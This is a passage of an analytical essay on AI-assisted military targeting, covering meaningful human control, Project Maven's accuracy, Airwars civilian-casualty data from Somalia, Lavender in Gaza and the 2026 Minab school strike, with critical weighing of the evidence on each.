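Campaigners call for more than responsibility. They want "meaningful human control", and the word "meaningful" is there to rule out a person who merely watches or clicks. Suchman discusses the idea in "Il/legal War", her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). She cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes five levels:

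1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey regards the first level, and possibly the second, as sufficient for meaningful control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre focus instead on what the operator knows. They argue that operators must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and have effective control through their training and the weapon's testing.

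The strike near Kunduz shows why the operator's knowledge matters more than the level of human control. Colonel Klein selected the target himself, which satisfies Sharkey's strictest level, but the attack fails Horowitz and Scharre's test because he did not have enough information to know that it was lawful. Their test could even apply to how targets are categorized, since an operator who must ensure that an attack is lawful cannot rely on a rule that treats every adult man as a militant. But the officials who write such rules are not operators, so a limit that binds only operators does not constrain them.

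Rules about autonomous weapons also don't cover systems that only recommend targets. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that these systems may let people hand over the moral burden of deciding who might live or die, even when a human formally makes every decision. The way a screen presents a recommendation can make its user more likely to accept it. One officer whom Manson quotes described his work with Maven's detections as "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is the third level on Sharkey's scale at best, and at that speed the officer's approval may add little human control.

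### Control over the decision to fight

Suchman had taken part in the treaty discussions, and her chapter summarises her 2016 briefing to the meeting in Geneva. She argued there that no fully autonomous weapon could obey the principle of distinction. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, and soldiers are expected to apply that definition with common sense. She said nobody can translate this definition into a recognition algorithm. Her argument did not cover defensive systems that respond to unmistakable signals from uncrewed devices.

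Part of this argument is now weaker. Programs now learn to recognise many things that nobody can define, so the lack of a written definition is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2016. The remaining difficulty is missing evidence. Whether a man is taking a direct part in hostilities may depend on something he did yesterday out of sight of any sensor, and a better algorithm cannot recover that information.

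By 2025 Suchman regards the call for meaningful human control as "vital" but too narrow, because it rests on the assumption that armies can conduct war rationally if the right person is in charge of the weapon. She asks who controls the decision to go to war. Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early that year Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before a vote on the invasion. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use it to challenge the legality of the war. The invasion had gone ahead despite worldwide protests. Suchman thinks meaningful control would include institutions that can prevent an illegal war or punish those who start one.

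The example also shows a difficulty with her remedy. Congress and the House of Commons both voted for the invasion, so democratic control in the ordinary sense did not prevent it. She would answer that governments had misled the voters and their representatives, as Gun feared. That answer supports honest intelligence and independent courts at least as much as it supports democracy.

Suchman's allies in the campaign for legal limits want to forbid certain weapons and preserve human judgement in the use of others, while she wants governments to move money from algorithmic warfare into diplomacy, negotiated settlements and eventual demilitarisation. She is not calling for immediate disarmament, and in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"* she grants that there are valid reasons for military forces to exist. A rule about evidence can guide an officer who must decide tonight whether to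 bomb two fuel trucks, but the goal of demilitarisation cannot. Her approach better addresses the number of strikes, which rules for individual attacks do not restrict.

Defenders of military AI reply that whether the United States uses it depends partly on its adversaries. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, told Manson that "your adversaries are going to choose for you". Suchman rejects the idea that an arms race is inevitable and points to the size of American military spending. This answer is reasonable for the United States but much less convincing for Ukraine, which was defending itself against an invasion.

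### From drones to "AI"

Since 2020 Suchman has widened her criticism from drone strikes to military command networks, then university research, and now the decision to wage war. She remains more moderate than some who use her work. Fitzgerald dismisses accountability frameworks as based on illusions of human oversight, while Suchman still wants the law and human control to restrain armies.

As Suchman's subject widens, what she means by AI matters more. She calls the term "a highly mystifying label", and in 2022 she criticised Work and Schmidt's commission for writing as if it referred to a single thing. Wood and colleagues support her on this after surveying military systems that range from target recommendation to aircraft maintenance. They conclude that people should name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Work doesn't meet this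 standard when he claims that "artificial intelligence will improve target identification", and neither does the Maven team member who expresses confidence in "an algorithm".

Suchman's own conclusions do not always meet this standard either. Her objection to the category applies fully to Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to rank people as suspected militants. It barely applies to a South Korean anti-tank missile that Wood and colleagues describe, since a tank is a military object by any definition. The concern with the missile is its reliability. Its manufacturer advertises training on more than 800,000 video frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is less than ten hours of footage.

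Suchman makes the same kind of leap when she cites an investigation of predictive policing to support her doubts about military threat prediction. The investigation found that fewer than 1% of predictions matched reported crimes. Forecasting a burglary is a different task from recognising a vehicle that is already on the screen. The comparison works better for software that predicts who will become a threat.

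However, naming the system does not settle whether its use is acceptable. Wood and colleagues set aside the circumstances in which armies use each system, and acknowledge that these usually matter more than the system itself. The same vehicle detector can help a crew find tanks on a front line or follow a man whose movements resemble a militant's. Suchman's idea of an apparatus, which includes the analysts and their categories as well as the software, is better suited to explaining that difference than a list of technologies.

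## What the record of AI-assisted targeting shows

American special operations forces in Somalia were among the first to receive Project Maven's software. It reached their base at Baledogle in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. Maven's developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Katrina Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Manson adds that mistakes there carried less operational risk. Any mistakes would harm Somalis, so the choice of testing ground supports Suchman's concern about whose lives military technology devalues. But the operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it.

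### How well Maven recognises objects

Manson reports that the first generation of models had detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article in The Intercept, points out that the article does not tie these rates to Somalia. Operators in Somalia later found some use for the software. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were wrong.

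These figures may describe different errors, since a program can miss a truck or flag one that isn't there. Kraus's figure concerns false alarms, which waste the time of analysts who check them and may lead to someone's death if nobody does. The 30% and 10% figures could refer to either error or a mixture of both.

In 2024, Bloomberg reported a comparison between Maven and human analysts. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. Much of Maven's training data came from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain.

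The Pentagon uses the program alongside analysts, so it matters more whether the two together do better than the analysts alone. If the percentages are the shares of objects that each found, and each missed objects independently of the other, together they would have found about 94%. In practice both would struggle with the same objects, such as half-hidden trucks, so the gain would be smaller.

These results are dated because computer vision has since improved a great deal. More recent official claims are mostly about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that in a recent exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025), but this doesn't show how often the cell was right.

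Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the same agency, considers the technology mature and blames institutions for using it too little. But in *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) also explains why targeting is harder than other analysis. An analyst counting vehicles may only need to know that something is a tank, whereas an officer choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Models need recent, finely labelled images to make such distinctions, because enemies alter their equipment and use deception. Secrecy rules often keep those images from the developers.

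Pierson adds that the military has little doctrine for handling the confidence scores its programs produce. If a program labels a vehicle a rocket launcher with 80% confidence, an officer needs to know whether such labels have been right 80% of the time, and what else to check before firing. None of these tests measured whether Maven could recognise a "militant".

### Maven Smart System today

The military now uses Maven at a scale where even small error rates matter. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map-based platform that drew on 179 data sources in the Middle East command alone in 2024. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

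Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, during the conflict with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The military struck more than 1,000 on the first day, which researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, consider ten times what was possible before Maven.

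Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She warned that the ability to cross-check these targets was quietly eroding. The number of people doing the checking has also shrunk. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell that had used more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

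Suppose 20 people, each working twelve hours a day, checked 1,000 targets a day between them. Each target would get about fourteen minutes of one person's time. At 5,000 targets a day, it would get less than three. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can review the program's labels on screen. But that doesn't show that they have time to do so.

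### Whether AI has reduced civilian deaths

Airwars has records of alleged American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007, which allow a comparison of the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

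Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes thus accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Shabibi notes that one would expect more strikes if Maven met its goals of finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

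They are also what one would expect from the change in the rules. When the Trump administration lifted Obama's targeting rules in parts of Somalia in March 2017, it dropped a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians and let lower-ranking commanders approve attacks. Officials also widened the category of target without help from software. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that US forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, the Somali insurgent group, whereas previously that person also had to threaten the United States.

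Nine months of the "before" period fall after this change, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate strict rules from loose ones. It also doesn't cleanly separate strikes that used Maven from strikes that didn't. Operators disconnected the software, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret because the software could neither cause nor prevent deaths while nobody was using it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

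The higher toll per strike may be due to chance. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and four more harmful strikes would have raised that share to one in five. The counts also change. Common Dreams previously reported an Airwars minimum of 92 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, fewer than the 104 now listed for these four years alone.

Looser definitions also make official counts look better, as the Obama administration's rule on military-age males did. The Intercept (2019) described a case in which the military labeled a dead person a terrorist without explaining why and apparently without having linked that person to al-Shabaab.

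Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that AI increased harm either. Deaths might have risen further without Maven, and no public evidence rules this out. In response to Shabibi's questions, Palantir called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. The military could test that claim by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same place under the same rules.

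Such a test would also need reliable records of who died, and the journalist Azmat Khan found that the Pentagon's are poor. For The New York Times in 2021, she examined more than 1,300 of its confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against the Islamic State before Maven was in use there. She also visited dozens of sites that American aircraft had bombed. The military cited misidentification in only 4% of its assessments. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

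In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an Islamic State fighting position, and struck the building. The object was a child. A program trained to recognise people might have caught that mistake, so the case gives Robert Work's hypothesis some support.

Khan's sites were not a random sample, so her percentages may not hold for the whole air war. But the gap between her findings and the military's is large enough to matter for Work's argument, which relied on a study of attacks already recognised as mistakes. If investigators overlook most misidentifications, better recognition could save more people than official records suggest, but those records would also be poor evidence of whether Maven was saving them.

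### Barisha

American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, one night in October 2019. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away, near the Syrian village of Barisha, that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had been on their way home from work at an olive press.

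The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only this year, in Manson's book.

Maven succeeded at object recognition here, detecting a vehicle on the road that people had missed. If Barakat's account is right, the men inside were civilians, and Maven had noticed people whom others overlooked, as its defenders hope it will. On that account, the error came in the next step, when the commander treated the men as enemies and attacked them, although the detection did not show who they were. He was protecting troops in the middle of a raid and may have had other information, which the unreleased review might show. Still, without the detection, the men might well have driven home.

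### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Israel's Lavender system in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers told Abraham they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

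That check could catch the mistake when the system had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a man who had never joined either group. The officers said the army had approved the system's widespread use after a manual check of a sample showed it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

Even the 90% figure depends on what the army counted as membership. One source told Abraham that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training the system and had included civil defence workers. The number of suspects also depended on the score officers chose as the threshold for treating someone as a militant. Lowering it classified more people in the same population as militants, a clear example of Suchman's claim that the apparatus helps to make the enemy it recognises.

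The Israeli military disputes this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. No outside investigator has examined Lavender, so the case against it rests on anonymous officers, though six of them gave broadly consistent accounts from direct experience. If they are right about the scores, Lavender did more than cross-reference intelligence.

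Critics often also cite a remark that the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, made in the first days of the war. It is usually translated as saying that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". In a longer translation, he said the army was balancing accuracy against the extent of the damage and, for the moment, concentrating on maximum damage. In both versions he was talking about the bombing as a whole, so the remark bears on how the army used its weapons but is not evidence of how Lavender chose people.

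Suchman offers Gaza as proof of her case against automation, but Abraham's sources said the army widened its targeting first and then needed software to keep up. By their account, the army had previously struck only senior militant commanders in their homes, and had checked each one at length. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it extended these strikes to militants of every rank and could not produce names fast enough without software. This is good evidence for Suchman's prediction that armies will use such software to strike more, but weaker evidence that the software itself made the definition of a target worse, because officers also chose the 20-second reviews and decided how many bystanders they were willing to kill.

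### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first wave of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, three missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports at least 165 dead, including pupils, teachers and parents. A United Nations mission later reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that 123 children were killed.

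The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate school, with its own fence, public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target list still labeled it as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly set the coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images, and the missiles hit the building the officers had selected.

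Early reports blamed the school strike on people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said human analysts had missed both changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. He added that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades.

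Later reports give AI a larger role. In September, Outlook India reported that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence contributed to the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. These accounts are compatible, since analysts could have left a false entry on the list, Maven could have recommended it, and officers could have approved it. Just Security had already raised the possibility that software made an old mistake look like sound analysis.

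In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may be right, but a human who relies on the same wrong entry as the program adds little protection.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded them in July. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) said the department planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, so accounts of Maven's role rest on press reports.

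The Minab strike supports Suchman's distinction between hitting a target and choosing the right one, but it offers much less support for her criticism of categories. An enemy's naval base is a military objective under any reasonable definition, and the Americans mistakenly put a working primary school in that category. They had made a similar mistake in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

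Better checks of the data might well have saved the school. Pierson says computer vision is already good at tasks such as comparing a new satellite image with an old one. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally have asked for such a comparison if they had noticed something odd, but nobody could tell him whether they had. A program that compared images of every listed site would not have needed a reviewer to notice something odd first.

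Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Suchman would recognise the pattern of responding to failure with more automation. Here the response is reasonable, because a program can detect a new fence or playground without judging who is a militant. But officers would still need time to investigate its alerts, and witnesses at a Washington hearing in September doubted they would have it, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).
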